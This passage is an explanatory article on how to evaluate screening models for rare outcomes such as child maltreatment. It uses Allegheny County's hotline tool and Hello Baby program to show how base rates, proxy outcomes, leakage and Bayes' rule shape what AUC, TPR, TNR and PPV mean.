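# Evaluating screening models for rare adverse outcomes such as child maltreatment, and how AUC, true positive rate and true negative rate can mislead

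## What a screening model does and how its errors are counted

A screening model is a statistical model that estimates how likely an adverse event is for each person or family in a population, so that an agency can decide whom to look at or help first. Child welfare agencies in several parts of the United States run such models on government records to find children at risk of serious abuse or neglect. Such abuse or neglect is rare and agencies seldom observe it directly, which makes the models hard to judge. Their defenders tend to cite the AUC, the true positive rate or the true negative rate, all defined below. These figures can look good even when most of the families a model flags never go on to have the event.

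A screening model uses a formula to turn a family's records into a score, which is either a probability or a rank. For a newborn, the records might be the birth certificate and the parents' history with child protection, the courts and homelessness services. Developers get the formula from past cases with known outcomes, by finding the weights that best link the records to the outcome. The agency then picks a threshold, and the model flags families who score at or above it for some action. The threshold often reflects how many families the agency has the staff to visit, and the agency can move it without changing the formula.

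### Two uses in one county

Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, has about 1.2 million people and includes Pittsburgh. Its Department of Human Services (DHS) uses one model to screen calls to a child abuse hotline and another to offer services to families with newborns.

The hotline model is the older of the two. When someone reports a child as possibly neglected, a call screener decides whether to send an investigator. Since August 2016, the screener has had a score from the Allegheny Family Screening Tool (AFST) to help with that decision. Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan (2026), in *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems*, explain that the score runs from 1 to 20 and reflects the predicted risk that, if the county investigates, a court will order the child's removal from home within two years. State law requires an investigation of any report alleging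 abuse as the statute defines it, so the score matters only for the remaining reports, most of which concern neglect. If the score exceeds 17 and the household includes a child aged 16 or under, the system defaults to an investigation, and a supervisor must approve any decision not to investigate.

That rule covered 24% of reports in the second version of the tool, according to *Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (Vaithianathan, Kulick and colleagues, 2019). The developers had set the scale so that each point holds 5% of the scored children, so the top three points hold 15%. The share of reports is presumably higher because a report takes the highest score of any child on it.

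Allegheny County DHS (2024) notes that supervisors regularly override the default, and that the investigator who takes the case never sees the score. The department also lists Los Angeles County and three Colorado counties among the places with similar tools. The AFST is still in use. In October 2026, the department's web page on the model, *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, described it in the present tense as a support for professional judgment, not a replacement.

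The county uses the newborn model before anyone has made a report. Hello Baby, which the county launched in 2020, is a voluntary program for families with a baby. Allegheny County DHS's *Hello Baby* page describes it as "unaffiliated with child protective services". Parents learn at the hospital that the county will use its records to decide what to offer them, and they can opt out. If they don't, the county runs the model about six weeks after the birth.

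Families with the top 5% of scores qualify for the Priority tier, in which a social worker and a family engagement specialist from a community organization, Healthy Start, contact them and offer sustained help. Roughly the next quarter qualify for a visit from a neighborhood Family Center. The rest can use a website, a phone line and a texting service. Families can also refer themselves to the upper tiers, and doctors and midwives can refer them. Outreach workers receive only names, phone numbers and addresses, not the records behind the list, according to Allegheny County DHS (2020). Allegheny County DHS's *Fiscal Year 2026-27 Needs-Based Plan & Budget* (2025) reports that the program reached full countywide coverage in fiscal year 2022-23 and had 3,166 active families, of whom 1,830 enrolled in 2024-25.

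On the hotline, a mistaken flag can lead an investigator to visit a family that had no need of one. In Hello Baby, it leads to an offer that the family can refuse. The developers consider such errors unlikely to do harm. They worry more about filling scarce places with families who do not need them, and about the families whom the model fails to flag. Their view seems broadly right, though the offer carries some risk because the visiting workers must by law report any abuse they suspect. The developers cite evidence that this effect is small.

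### Four counts for Hello Baby

Hello Baby is a good running example because its developers published enough data to count its errors. In *Using a Predictive Risk Model to Prioritize Families for Prevention Services*, Vaithianathan, Benavides-Prado and colleagues (2025) started from the records of all 52,520 babies born to county residents between 2012 and 2015. Their outcome was removal from home because of maltreatment before the child's third birthday. They acknowledge that this is a proxy outcome, a recorded event used in place of harm that may have gone unseen. Removal happened to 18.13 children per 1,000, which is the base rate.

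The developers fitted the model on 39,365 of the births and tested it on the other 13,155, keeping siblings in the same group. They started with 459 candidate facts about the child and parents, and the final model uses 59. They left out race, which added no predictive power, and records that the county holds only for people on public insurance, such as mental health treatment. On the test births, the model reached an AUC of 0.93, and the 5% of children with the highest scores accounted for 54.1% of all removals. All these children were born years before Hello Baby began, so the results describe what happened to families who had not been offered the program.

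Each child in the test falls into one of four groups. A true positive is a child whose family the model flags and whom a court later removes. A false positive is flagged but not removed, a false negative is removed but not flagged, and a true negative is neither flagged nor removed. The size of each group follows from the published base rate, flag rate and share of removals that the model flagged. At a base rate of 18.13 per 1,000, about 181 of 10,000 births end in removal. The model flags 5% of the births, or 500. Those 500 include 54.1% of the removals, so there are about 98 true positives. Subtraction gives about 402 false positives, 83 false negatives and 9,417 true negatives.

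| Per 10,000 births | Removed by age 3 | Not removed by age 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged (top 5% of scores) | 98 true positives | 402 false positives | 500 |
| Not flagged | 83 false negatives | 9,417 true negatives | 9,500 |
| Total | 181 | 9,819 | 10,000 |

These counts are reconstructed, not published, but they can be checked against an earlier methodology report. *Implementing the Hello Baby Prevention Program in Allegheny County* (Vaithianathan, Putnam-Hornstein and Benavides-Prado, 2020) reports 662 flags among the test births and a removal rate of 20.0% among those flagged. Those figures imply about 132 true positives, 530 false positives, 112 false negatives and 12,381 true negatives, or 100, 403, 85 and 9,412 per 10,000 births. These differ slightly from the reconstructed counts because removals were a little more common among the test births, at about 18.5 per 1,000,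 than in the whole cohort.

A "false" positive in this table means only that no court removed the child. In the full cohort, about 31% of the children in the Priority group had a child welfare case opened by age three, while a court removed about 20%, so some of the 402 false positives came from families in real difficulty. A child can also suffer abuse that never comes to a court's attention, and that child counts as a negative.

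### The rates and their denominators

Every rate in common use divides one of these counts or totals by a larger total. Much of the confusion about the rates comes from losing track of which total is the denominator. The table below gives each rate with its denominator.

| Rate | Also called | Denominator | Share of that group counted | Hello Baby |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | Prevalence | All births | Removed | 181 / 10,000 = 1.8% |
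| Flag rate | | All births | Flagged | 500 / 10,000 = 5.0% |
| True positive rate (TPR) | Sensitivity, recall | Children removed | Flagged | 98 / 181 = 54% |
| True negative rate (TNR) | Specificity | Children not removed | Not flagged | 9,417 / 9,819 = 96% |
| False positive rate (FPR) | One minus the TNR | Children not removed | Flagged | 402 / 9,819 = 4.1% |
| Positive predictive value (PPV) | Precision | Children flagged | Removed | 98 / 500 = 19.6% |
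| Negative predictive value (NPV) | | Children not flagged | Not removed | 9,417 / 9,500 = 99.1% |

The TPR, TNR and FPR measure how often the model flagged, or did not flag, children with a given outcome, so their denominators are the column totals in the table of counts. They are useful for studying a model afterwards, when everyone knows which children a court removed. A caseworker with a new list of names knows which children the model flagged, but will not know their outcomes for three years. The PPV and NPV suit the caseworker because their denominators are the row totals, the numbers of children flagged and not flagged.

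The FPR is probably the easiest of these to misread. An FPR of 4.1% means that the model flags 4.1% of the children who stay at home, not that 4.1% of flags are false. The share of flags that are false is 402 out of 500, or 80%, which equals one minus the PPV. The NPV can also mislead. Removals are so rare that the NPV would be 98.2% even if the model flagged nobody, so an NPV of 99.1% is weaker assurance about the families without a flag than it seems.

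Specialists also mix up the denominators. In the abstract and results table of their 2025 paper, Vaithianathan and colleagues report a recall of 19.9% and a precision of 54.1%, but the labels are swapped. Precision is the removal rate among flagged children, and recall is the share of all removals that were among flagged children. The 2020 methodology report by Vaithianathan and colleagues labels the same two numbers correctly. A reader with only the 2025 paper could find the error by working out the counts. If 54.1% of the 500 flagged children had later been removed, there would be about 270 removals in the flagged group alone, but the whole population of 10,000 has only 181.

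Every rate in the table except the base rate depends on where the agency sets the threshold. If the agency lowers it, the model flags more families, and the TPR and the FPR both rise. For example, suppose the county flagged Hello Baby's middle tier, the Family Center group, as well as the Priority group. It would then flag 3,866 of the 13,155 test births, or 29%. The TPR would rise from 54% to 97%, and the FPR from about 4% to about 28%.

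The ROC (receiver operating characteristic) curve plots the TPR against the FPR at every possible threshold. The two thresholds just described give two points on Hello Baby's curve. The AUC is the area under that curve. It equals 1 for a model that ranks every removed child above every child who was not removed, and 0.5 for a model that ranks children at random.

The AUC is also the chance that a randomly chosen child whom a court removed has a higher score than a randomly chosen child whom it did not, with a tie counting as half. For Hello Baby, that happens in about 93 of every 100 such pairs. For the second version of the AFST, which has to sort families whom someone has already reported, the figure is about 76. The 2019 report by Vaithianathan and colleagues explains the AUC in the same way, except that it calls the two children a "true positive" and a "true negative". Those terms properly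 describe a child's outcome together with whether the model flagged the child, but the pairs involve no flags because the AUC compares scores across all thresholds rather than at a single one.

Hello Baby has an AUC of 0.93. At the threshold the county chose, it flags 54% of removals and does not flag 96% of the children who are never removed. Yet about four in five of its flags are false, because children who stay at home outnumber removals by 54 to one. The 4% who are wrongly flagged come to 402 families, compared with 98 flagged correctly.

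## Fixing the population, the outcome and the test data

The Hello Baby counts depend on choices the developers made before fitting a model. Other choices would have produced a different base rate, and so a different balance of true and false flags. An evaluator should start by writing down who the model screens, what counts as the outcome, over what period, and whether the unit is a child, a referral or a family.

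Hello Baby's outcome period starts at birth, but the county does not run the model until about six weeks later. Under the published definition, a removal in the first month of life counts as an event, although the program could not have reached the family in time to prevent it.

### How far the base rate moves

New Zealand shows the effect of the population most clearly, because researchers there could link benefit and child protection records for a whole country. Vaithianathan, Maloney and colleagues (2012), in *Vulnerable Children*, studied children born between January 2003 and June 2006. Their outcome was a substantiated finding of abuse or neglect by age five, which means that a social worker had gathered enough evidence to record maltreatment. Of all New Zealand children, 5.4% had such a finding. The rate was 13% among children whose family received a main welfare benefit before the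 child turned two, and 1.4% among children never seen on a benefit by that age. (The main text of the report gives the 1.4% for children never on a benefit by age five, but its counts reproduce the figure for age two.)

The model, which New Zealand never put into use, scored only children on a benefit. They made up a third of all children and 83% of those who later had a finding of maltreatment. Restricting the model to them more than doubled the base rate but left 17% of cases without a score. A TPR calculated only on the scored population omits those cases. Children with first-spell scores in the top two tenths made up 44% of those with findings in the benefit population, but only 37% of those with findings nationwide.

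The base rate also depends on the unit of analysis. The New Zealand researchers scored benefit "spells", and a new spell began whenever a family returned to a benefit, changed benefit type or changed caregivers. In *Children in the Public Benefit System at Risk of Maltreatment*, Vaithianathan, Maloney and colleagues (2013) report a maltreatment finding for 15.0% of the 103,397 spells and 13.3% of the 57,986 children. Children at high risk tended to have more spells, so they were counted more often in the spell-based rate.

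An evaluator of a hotline screening model can count either children or referrals. *A case study of algorithm-assisted decision making in child maltreatment hotline screening* (Chouldechova, Putnam-Hornstein and colleagues, 2018) describes Allegheny data with 76,964 records, one for each child on each referral, covering 36,840 referrals and 47,305 children. If a caller names three siblings and a court later removes one of them, the outcome rate is one in three when counted by child and one in one when counted by referral. The developers of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool trained it on child records, but the screener decides about the whole referral, so an evaluator who wants to know how often that decision is right should count referrals.

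The base rate also depends on the period over which the outcome is measured. Among New Zealand children who reached the top 20% of risk and went on to have a finding, a little over a fifth had it within a year and fewer than half within two years. Even for the same children, the base rate would be much lower with a one-year outcome than with a five-year outcome.

*Los Angeles County Risk Stratification Model*, by Putnam-Hornstein, Vaithianathan and colleagues, uses removal within 24 months of a referral as its outcome. The people they consulted wanted an outcome close enough to the referral to be relevant, but far enough away to leave time for help. About a third of the removals still resulted from the investigation already under way, which left little chance of prevention. It would be sensible to report these removals separately.

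The table compares these base rates with others from Allegheny County. The hotline figures come from Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Developing Predictive Risk Models to Support Child Maltreatment Hotline Screening Decisions* (2017). They exclude the abuse reports that go straight to investigation under state law. "Screened out" means hotline staff closed the referral without an investigation.

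| Population | Outcome and period | Unit | Base rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All New Zealand children | Substantiated finding by age 5 | Child | 5.4% |
| New Zealand children on a main benefit before age 2 | Substantiated finding by age 5 | Child | 13% |
| New Zealand children on a main benefit before age 2 | Substantiated finding by age 5 | Benefit spell | 15% |
| New Zealand children not on a benefit by age 2 | Substantiated finding by age 5 | Child | 1.4% |
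| Los Angeles children under investigation | Removal within 24 months | Child on a referral | 13.8% |
| Allegheny children, referral investigated | Removal within 2 years | Child on a referral | 13% |
| Allegheny children, referral screened out | Removal within 2 years | Child on a referral | 5% |
| Allegheny births | Child welfare case opened by age 3 | Child | 3.7% |
| Allegheny births | Removal by age 3 | Child | 1.8% |
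| Allegheny births | Death or near-death from violence, accident or maltreatment by age 3 | Child | 0.18% |

Removal is more than seven times as common in the Los Angeles sample as among Allegheny births. This difference is weak evidence about how safe children are in the two counties, because every child in the Los Angeles sample had already been reported and the agency had decided to investigate. Among children whom Allegheny investigates, the removal rate is almost the same as in the Los Angeles sample. The difference is still large for a model, because children who stay at home outnumber those removed by about six to one in the Los Angeles sample, compared with 54 to one among Allegheny births.

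An overall rate can also hide wide variation between groups. In Los Angeles, the rate ranged from 8.0% for Asian and Pacific Islander children to 19.7% for Black children.

The written definition should also say who drops out of the data. The Hello Baby developers excluded children who died during the outcome period from the training data, because a court could no longer remove them. A baby killed by a parent before any removal would be missing from those data instead of counting as an event. If a family leaves the county, the county may never learn of a removal elsewhere and would count the child as safe. In the early AFST data, records for later years were more complete because the law had required the county to erase some older abuse reports.

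### What each outcome picks up besides harm

Every model in the table except the check against deaths uses a proxy outcome, and each proxy partly records what adults decided to do.

Re-referral, when someone reports the same child again, is common. In Allegheny County, 53% of children whose referral was screened out were referred again within two years, as were 45% of those investigated. The first version of the AFST predicted re-referral alongside removal. The 2019 report by Vaithianathan and colleagues explains why the second version does not. A child could score high because parents in a custody dispute kept calling the hotline. Initial reports were also the most racially disproportionate step in the process, so a model of future reports gave too much weight to Black children. The rate of reporting can also change with the law. At the end of 2014, Pennsylvania widened the group of people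 who must report suspected abuse, and referrals rose.

Substantiation depends less on callers and more on the investigator. Allegheny County could not use it as an outcome because most of its reports were neglect-type, and it had no very meaningful definition of substantiated maltreatment for these. In Los Angeles, people the developers consulted objected that substantiation is largely up to the agency and its workers. A child may also still be unsafe after a report is unsubstantiated. *Medicaid claims alone have high sensitivity but low specificity*, a study of predicting abuse from insurance claims, cites research in which unsubstantiated reports strongly predicted later substantiated ones, fatal injuries and emergency visits.

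A single label can also cover different events. In the New Zealand benefit population, 9.4% of children had a finding of emotional abuse and 1.7% had one of physical or sexual abuse. A model of "maltreatment" in that population mostly predicts emotional abuse and neglect. Separate models had an AUC of 79% for neglect and 68% for physical or sexual abuse.

Developers prefer removal as the outcome mainly because it requires a court. The Los Angeles team had earlier coded six candidate outcomes, from any new referral to a case opening, and chose removal partly because lawyers and judges take part in it. Chouldechova and colleagues add that call screeners do not decide on removals. This makes a high score less likely to cause the removal it predicts.

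These are good reasons, but removal still measures the system's response to a family. If investigators look harder at some groups, or judges hold them to a stricter standard, those groups will have more removals even if their children are harmed no more often. The gap between 8.0% and 19.7% in Los Angeles could reflect different needs, different treatment or both, and removal data alone cannot separate them. An evaluator should name the proxy in every sentence that reports a result. Allegheny County does not always do this. Its web page on the AFST describes the score as the likelihood of "a child experiencing harm within two years", but the model predicts removal.

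Deaths and critical injuries depend least on anyone's judgment, but they are too rare to train on. For the first AFST, the county could find only 21 children who died or nearly died from maltreatment more than 50 days after a referral, a gap meant to ensure that the incident was new. Hotline staff had screened out 10 of the 21.

Such events work better as a check on a model trained on something else. In the 2025 Hello Baby paper, Vaithianathan and colleagues found that children in the top 5% of scores were 5.5 times as likely as other children to die or nearly die from violence, accident or maltreatment. That implies the top 5% accounted for about 23% of these events, compared with 54% of removals. The model identifies children in danger, but it is much better at identifying those who will be removed. Some of the gap is presumably due to accidents unrelated to maltreatment.

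### When the record is wrong

Even a well-chosen proxy contains mistakes, and they do more damage when the outcome is rare. Suppose that 200 of 10,000 children are maltreated and the agency records all of them, but it also wrongly records maltreatment for 1% of the other 9,800. That adds 98 false cases, so about a third of the 298 recorded cases are false. If half of the children were maltreated, the same error rate would add only 50 false cases to 5,000 true ones, or about 1% of the record.

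A perfect model would flag exactly the 200 true cases. Measured against these records, its TPR would be 200 out of 298, or 67%, so an evaluator would conclude that it misses a third of maltreated children.

Missed cases make the data worse, and they can do so while barely changing the base rate. If the agency records only 100 of the 200 true cases and still adds 98 false ones, the recorded base rate is 1.98%, close to the true 2%, even though about half the recorded cases are false and half the true ones are missing. Measured against these records, the perfect model would have a TPR of 51% and a PPV of 50%.

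Label error can also make a model look better than it is. In this example, the false cases were unrelated to the model's inputs. In practice, a family with a long history in government records may be more likely to have a doubtful report upheld. A model that uses the same history would then predict the mistakes along with the true cases, and the evaluator would count both as successes. Adjusting the AUC or the TPR cannot correct this, so the evaluator needs a sample of independently reviewed cases or a second source of data on harm.

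### Families whom nobody investigates

Some outcomes are missing from the data because nobody checked for them. An agency learns much more about the families it investigates than about the rest, so maltreatment is more likely to stay hidden in unflagged families. Each of these hidden cases is a false negative that gets counted as a true negative.

This inflates the TPR. Suppose that a model flags 120 of 200 maltreated children, and that the agency confirms all 120. Of the 80 whom the model misses, only 40 ever come to official notice. The records show 160 cases, 120 of them flagged, for a TPR of 75%. The real figure is 60%. (A visit may also prevent the event it was meant to detect, which distorts the count in the other direction.)

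A screen's measured TPR can depend heavily on how researchers look for the cases it missed. *A validated Screening instrument for Child Abuse and Neglect (SCAN)* reports on abuse screening of 24,963 children at hospital emergency departments, of whom 102 (0.4%) had abuse confirmed by a consensus diagnosis. When the researchers added child protection reports on children who had screened negative, the number of cases rose to 209 (0.8%). Because all 107 added children had screened negative, the screen's TPR on the wider count could not exceed 49%, even if it had caught all of the original 102. A report is weaker evidence than a diagnosis, and some of the 107 may not have been abused, but a TPR based on the first count alone would have been far too high.

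The AFST's training data has this problem. The developers had 82,211 records of children on referrals for the second version, but trained and tested it only on the 45,801 in which the county had investigated. The test results therefore cover only children whom a screener had already judged worth investigating, while the county uses the score on everyone referred through the hotline, before a screener makes that judgment.

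Chouldechova and colleagues call this the selective labels problem, a term from research on bail, where a court learns whether a defendant reoffends only if a judge releases them. Bail researchers can sometimes treat cases as if they had been randomly assigned to judges who decide independently. That approach does not carry over easily to Allegheny, where screeners sit together and discuss their calls. A partial substitute is to test the models on screened-out children who are soon referred again and investigated on the new referral. Early analyses suggested that the models still performed well on these children, but the children are not a random sample of the screened-out group, because someone was worried enough to call again.

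Ideally, developers would train on children whose families had received no intervention. According to the 2017 report by the Allegheny County Department of Human Services, such data never exist in child protection, because the agency's own decisions affect what happens to the child. The AFST's score therefore assumes an investigation, and every statement of the result should include that condition. The 5% removal rate among screened-out children does not directly measure the danger they faced, because most of them could reach a court only through a later report.

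This is less of a problem for Hello Baby because its test births came before the program, so no flag could have affected which families were watched. But agencies still knew some families much better than others at the time, and the model relies on many of the same records. Now that the program is running, outreach workers often see flagged families and must report suspected abuse, so an evaluation on recent births would face the full problem.

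### Checking the AFST against hospital records

Evaluators can address both proxies and missing outcomes by using data from outside the child protection system. For the second version of the AFST, the developers linked referrals to records from UPMC Children's Hospital of Pittsburgh, which treats most children in the county. The hospital records the injuries it treats, such as broken arms, whether or not a screener sent an investigator.

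The study compared children on referrals that met the tool's high-risk rule with children on other referrals, and counted hospital and emergency visits after the referral. It reported the results as odds ratios, which are the odds of a visit in the high-risk group divided by the odds in the rest, so 1 means no association. It also included cancer as a "placebo" outcome. Maltreatment does not cause childhood cancer, so a score that measures the risk of maltreatment should not predict it.

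| Type of visit | All children | Black children | Non-Black children |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 1.73 | 1.41 | 1.89 |
| Abusive injury | 1.46 | 1.23 | 1.60 |
| Suicide | 1.71 | 1.30 | 2.23 |
| Cancer (placebo) | 1.23 | 0.90 | 1.68 |

The association with injuries is evidence that the score measures more than the county's own practices. But the table does not support the further suggestion, in the 2019 report by Vaithianathan and colleagues, that the tool identifies children at risk of abuse-related injuries only. Among non-Black children, the odds ratio for cancer is 1.68 (95% confidence interval 1.16 to 2.43), which is higher than their odds ratio for abusive injury. For all children, the confidence interval for cancer is 0.95 to 1.61, which includes both no association and one as strong as that for abusive injury.

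Because cancer is rare, the result could be partly chance. It could also mean that families with high scores use this hospital more, or have children in poorer health generally. The association is also weaker for abusive injury than for injuries of any kind, which would be unexpected for a score specific to abuse.

The 82,211 observations that the developers label as children are records of children on referrals, and they cover only 46,507 individuals. The intervals are too narrow unless the analysis allowed for children who appear more than once. "Abusive injury" is also a clinician's judgment. A December 2024 study in *JAMA Network Open*, led by Fereshteh Salimi-Jazi of Stanford University, found that clinicians were more likely to suspect abuse when the injured child was Black, according to MDedge. Hospital codes may therefore share some of the hotline's biases, even though they are independent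 of it.

### Keeping the test data separate

A model can look accurate on its training cases because the developers fitted it to the quirks of those cases, so they hold back other cases to test it on. The test is fair only if the held-back cases have not influenced the model in any way. Statisticians call such influence leakage.

The first version of the AFST had two kinds of leakage. Its developers randomly assigned 70% of the records to the training set and 30% to the test set. Each record represented one child on one referral, so siblings named in the same call could be split between the two sets. Siblings have the same parents, so their records contain largely the same jail, benefit and treatment histories, and courts often remove them together. A test record could therefore be nearly a copy of a training record, including the outcome. Chouldechova and colleagues, who included several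 of the tool's developers, disclosed the mistake in 2018 and identified the split referrals as the main cause of the inflated results. They also wrote that the same child could appear in both sets through different referrals. The 2019 report says that no child did, but it acknowledges that siblings were split.

The other leak came from the choice of predictors. The developers started with more than 800 variables and used the full set of records, including the test records, to choose the 71 in the removal model. With so many candidates, some will correlate with the outcome by chance. Because the developers used the test records in the selection, some of that chance correlation carried over into the test.

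The original report gave an AUC between 76.9% and 78.3%. When the team rebuilt the model as closely as they could and tested it on a clean split, the AUC was 74%. They point out that the error did not change the scores that screeners saw, and say that finding it earlier would not have affected the decision to deploy. They may be right, but three or four points is a large difference for this field. When the developers compared three advanced methods for the second version, the AUCs were within about half a point of each other.

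Later models avoid the sibling problem by assigning related records to the same set. The second AFST keeps all the children on a referral together. The Los Angeles model does the same and also keeps each child's repeated referrals together, and Hello Baby extends the rule to half-siblings. The 2013 New Zealand paper by Vaithianathan and colleagues describes only a random split, although many children had several spells. Its AUC comes from the 30% validation sample, but its figures for maltreatment at each risk level come from the full sample, most of which the researchers had used to fit the model.

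Leakage can also occur because administrative databases are updated over time, and a field that looks like background information may have been filled in after the event. The Los Angeles team dropped several predictors from an earlier California model because they seemed likely to include such later information. An evaluator should check whether each predictor's value would have been in the system at the time of scoring.

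Even a clean random split tests a model on data from the same years it was trained on. The county introduced the two versions of the AFST in 2016 and 2018, but both used referrals from 2010 to 2014, before Pennsylvania's new reporting rules took effect. Chouldechova and colleagues therefore also held out the most recent year of data as a test set. This is closer to what an agency does when it applies a finished model to next year's families, and an evaluator with enough years of records should do the same.

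## From true positive and true negative rates to what a flag means

Suppose developers have chosen their population and outcome carefully, kept their test data clean, and measured a TPR of 54% and a TNR of 96%. A caseworker still cannot tell from these figures alone how likely a court is to remove a child from a flagged family. That probability also depends on the base rate, and people who ignore the base rate usually guess much too high.

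### Working in counts

Munro (2004), in *A simpler way to understand the results of risk assessment instruments*, gives child protection workers an example in which 20% of families in a population are abusive. An instrument flags 90% of the abusive families and correctly leaves 80% of the others unflagged. How likely is a flagged family to be abusive? When researchers asked doctors similar questions, the great majority answered between 70% and 90%.

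The question is much easier to answer by counting families. Of 100 families, 20 are abusive. The instrument flags 18 of them and 16 of the other 80. Of the 34 flagged families, 18 are abusive, or 53%.

Professional training does not reliably prevent the mistake. Munro recounts how a student of the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer visited 20 public health centres in Germany, presenting himself as a man with no risk factors for HIV. He asked the counsellors how likely such a man was to have the virus if he tested positive. About one in 10,000 such men had it, and the test sequence, with a TNR of 99.99%, would give about one of the others a false positive. The right answer was therefore about 50%. Ten counsellors told him that a positive result was certain to be correct, and five said 99.9%.

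In child protection the base rate can vary a hundredfold with the population. One instrument for sorting new referrals had a TPR of 69% and a TNR of 74%. If 400 of 1,000 referred families are abusive, it flags 276 of them and 156 of the others, for a PPV of 64%. If an agency used an equally accurate instrument on the general population, where Munro puts the rate at 4 per 1,000, it would flag about 3 abusive families and 259 others. The PPV would be about 1%. (The article prints this as 0.12, but 3 divided by 262 is 0.011. A reader can catch the slip because the counts are on the page.)

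The difference matters for how workers treat a family. People tend to notice evidence that supports a judgment they have already made, so a worker who takes a flag as near-certain may read ambiguous evidence as confirmation. Munro recommends treating the result as a hypothesis to test, which is sensible when the PPV is 64%. When the PPV is 1%, about 99 of every 100 flags are false.

### Bayes' rule

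The same calculation works as a formula, which statisticians call Bayes' rule:

PPV = (base rate × TPR) / (base rate × TPR + (1 − base rate) × FPR)

The numerator is the share of the whole population the model flags correctly. The denominator adds the share it flags wrongly, which gives the flag rate. For Hello Baby, the numerator is 0.0181 × 0.541, or 0.98% of all births, and the denominator is 5.0%, so the PPV is 19.6%.

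The rule is simpler in odds. The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it does not. In that form:

odds after a flag = odds before the flag × (TPR / FPR)

The likelihood ratio is the TPR divided by the FPR. It measures how many times as often the model flags children who have the outcome as children who do not. For Hello Baby it is 54.1% divided by 4.1%, or about 13. Before the model runs, the odds of removal for a newborn are 1 to 54. A flag multiplies those odds by about 13, to about 1 to 4, which is a probability of about 20%.

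Using odds separates the information the flag adds from the risk that was already there. Hello Baby's flag adds a lot, since few single facts about a family would multiply the odds of removal by 13. But the odds start so low that the likelihood ratio would have to be 54 for a flag to be right half the time.

An agency could reach that figure only by cutting false flags. If the model caught all 181 removals in 10,000 births but still wrongly flagged 402 children, its PPV would rise only to 31%. If it kept its present TPR and lowered the FPR from 4.1% to 1.0%, the PPV would reach 50%. That change would raise the TNR from 96% to 99%, which a reader could easily mistake for a minor improvement.

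The 2020 methodology report by Vaithianathan and colleagues puts births in the county at about 13,141 a year, so a 5% flag rate would give the program a workload of about 657 Priority families a year. Without the program, about 130 of those families would be expected to have the child removed by the child's third birthday.

### What the lack of a flag means

For families without a flag, the likelihood ratio is (1 − TPR) / TNR, which is 0.48 for Hello Baby. The lack of a flag therefore roughly halves the odds of removal, and the risk falls from 1.8% to 0.9%.

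The NPV presents the same change as a move from 98.2% to 99.1%, which looks like almost nothing. Both descriptions are correct.

*Predictive Validity Performance Indicators in Violence Risk Assessment* (Singh, 2013) describes two measures that make such figures more concrete. The first is the number of people rated low risk whom an institution could release for each one who goes on to be violent. For Hello Baby, the equivalent is about 113 unflagged children who stay at home for each one removed. The second, the "number needed to detain", is usually defined as the number of people an institution must detain to prevent one violent act. It is calculated as one divided by the PPV, which assumes that detention always works. For Hello Baby, this gives about five Priority families for each removal. Offering home visits prevents only some removals, so Hello Baby would have to reach more than five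 families to prevent one.

### Why accuracy is the wrong summary

Accuracy is the share of all cases that the model classifies correctly. Hello Baby correctly classifies 98 removals and 9,417 non-removals, so its accuracy is 95.2%. A model that flagged nobody would correctly classify all 9,819 children who stay at home, so its accuracy would be 98.2%. Singh calls such predictions "betting the base rate".

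Compared with a model that flags nobody, each true flag corrects one error and each false flag adds one. Flagging therefore improves accuracy only if more than half of the flags are true. When the outcome is rare, a useful screening model often has more false flags than true ones, which makes it less accurate than a model that flags nobody.

*Detection and Diagnostic Overall Accuracy Measures of Medical Tests* gives accuracy as a weighted average of the TPR and the TNR, where the TPR is weighted by the base rate and the TNR by one minus the base rate. With a base rate of 1.8%, the TNR has 98.2% of the weight, so accuracy is close to the TNR. The rarer the outcome, the less accuracy depends on whether the model finds any cases.

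None of this counts against Hello Baby, because accuracy treats an unnecessary offer of help as being as bad as a missed removal, and agencies are unlikely to agree. But 95% accuracy is not evidence for a model of this kind, since flagging no one would be more accurate.

### Two tools that catch the same share of removals

The second version of the AFST is a useful comparison. In their 2019 report, Vaithianathan and colleagues tested its high-risk rule on referrals they had not used to build the model. The rule flagged 23.8% of these referrals. A court removed at least one child within two years in 47.6% of the flagged referrals. The rule flagged 53.7% of all referrals that led to a removal in that period.

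Those three figures determine the rest. True flags are 47.6% of 23.8%, or 11.3% of all referrals. Since that is 53.7% of the referrals with a removal, the base rate must be 21.1%. False flags are the remaining 12.5% of referrals, which is 15.8% of the referrals without a removal. (The base rate is above the 13% for individual children in the county's earlier data partly because a referral counts if a court removes any child on it.)

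| | Hello Baby | AFST, version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Tested on | Births | Investigated referrals |
| Base rate | 1.8% | 21.1% |
| Flag rate | 5.0% | 23.8% |
| TPR | 54.1% | 53.7% |
| FPR | 4.1% | 15.8% |
| Likelihood ratio of a flag | 13.2 | 3.4 |
| PPV | 19.6% | 47.6% |
| NPV | 99.1% | 87.2% |
| Accuracy | 95.2% | 77.8% |
| Accuracy of flagging nobody | 98.2% | 78.9% |

The two tools catch almost the same share of removals. Hello Baby has the lower FPR, and its flag multiplies the odds of removal by about four times as much as an AFST flag does. Yet an AFST flag is more than twice as likely to be followed by a removal, because the AFST starts from much higher odds, about 1 to 4. An average investigated referral is slightly more likely to lead to a removal within two years, the AFST's time frame, than a family Hello Baby flags as Priority is to have one within three.

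Labels such as "high risk" therefore mean little outside the population being screened. The AFST also has a low-risk rule, which recommends closing a referral without investigation. It applied to 4.1% of test referrals, and a court removed a child in 7.6% of those. This removal rate is about a third of the average for referrals but about four times the average for newborns in the same county.

Bayes' rule shows how much of the difference in PPV comes from the base rate. With the AFST's TPR and FPR and Hello Baby's base rate, 10,000 births would produce 97 true flags and about 1,550 false ones, for a PPV of about 6%. With Hello Baby's rates and the AFST's base rate, the PPV would be about 78%. (By the same reasoning, a test set that developers had artificially balanced to contain half removals would give Hello Baby a PPV of 93%.)

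### Why the TPR and TNR also move

These swapped figures depend on the assumption that a model keeps its TPR and TNR when it moves to a new population. Textbooks and tutorials often teach this. *Foundational Statistical Principles in Medical Research* advises readers to treat both rates as inherently stable in practice, though it notes that they can vary indirectly with prevalence. Singh calls it a misconception that the rates are intrinsic to an instrument. Singh's view is more appropriate for a model that forecasts removals.

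van Amsterdam (2024), in *A causal viewpoint on prediction model performance under changes in case-mix*, explains when the assumption holds. In many diagnoses, a disease that the patient already has causes the signs that the test detects. If the disease becomes more common but each case looks the same as before, the test will detect the same share of cases, so the TPR and TNR stay put. The chance that a positive result is correct changes.

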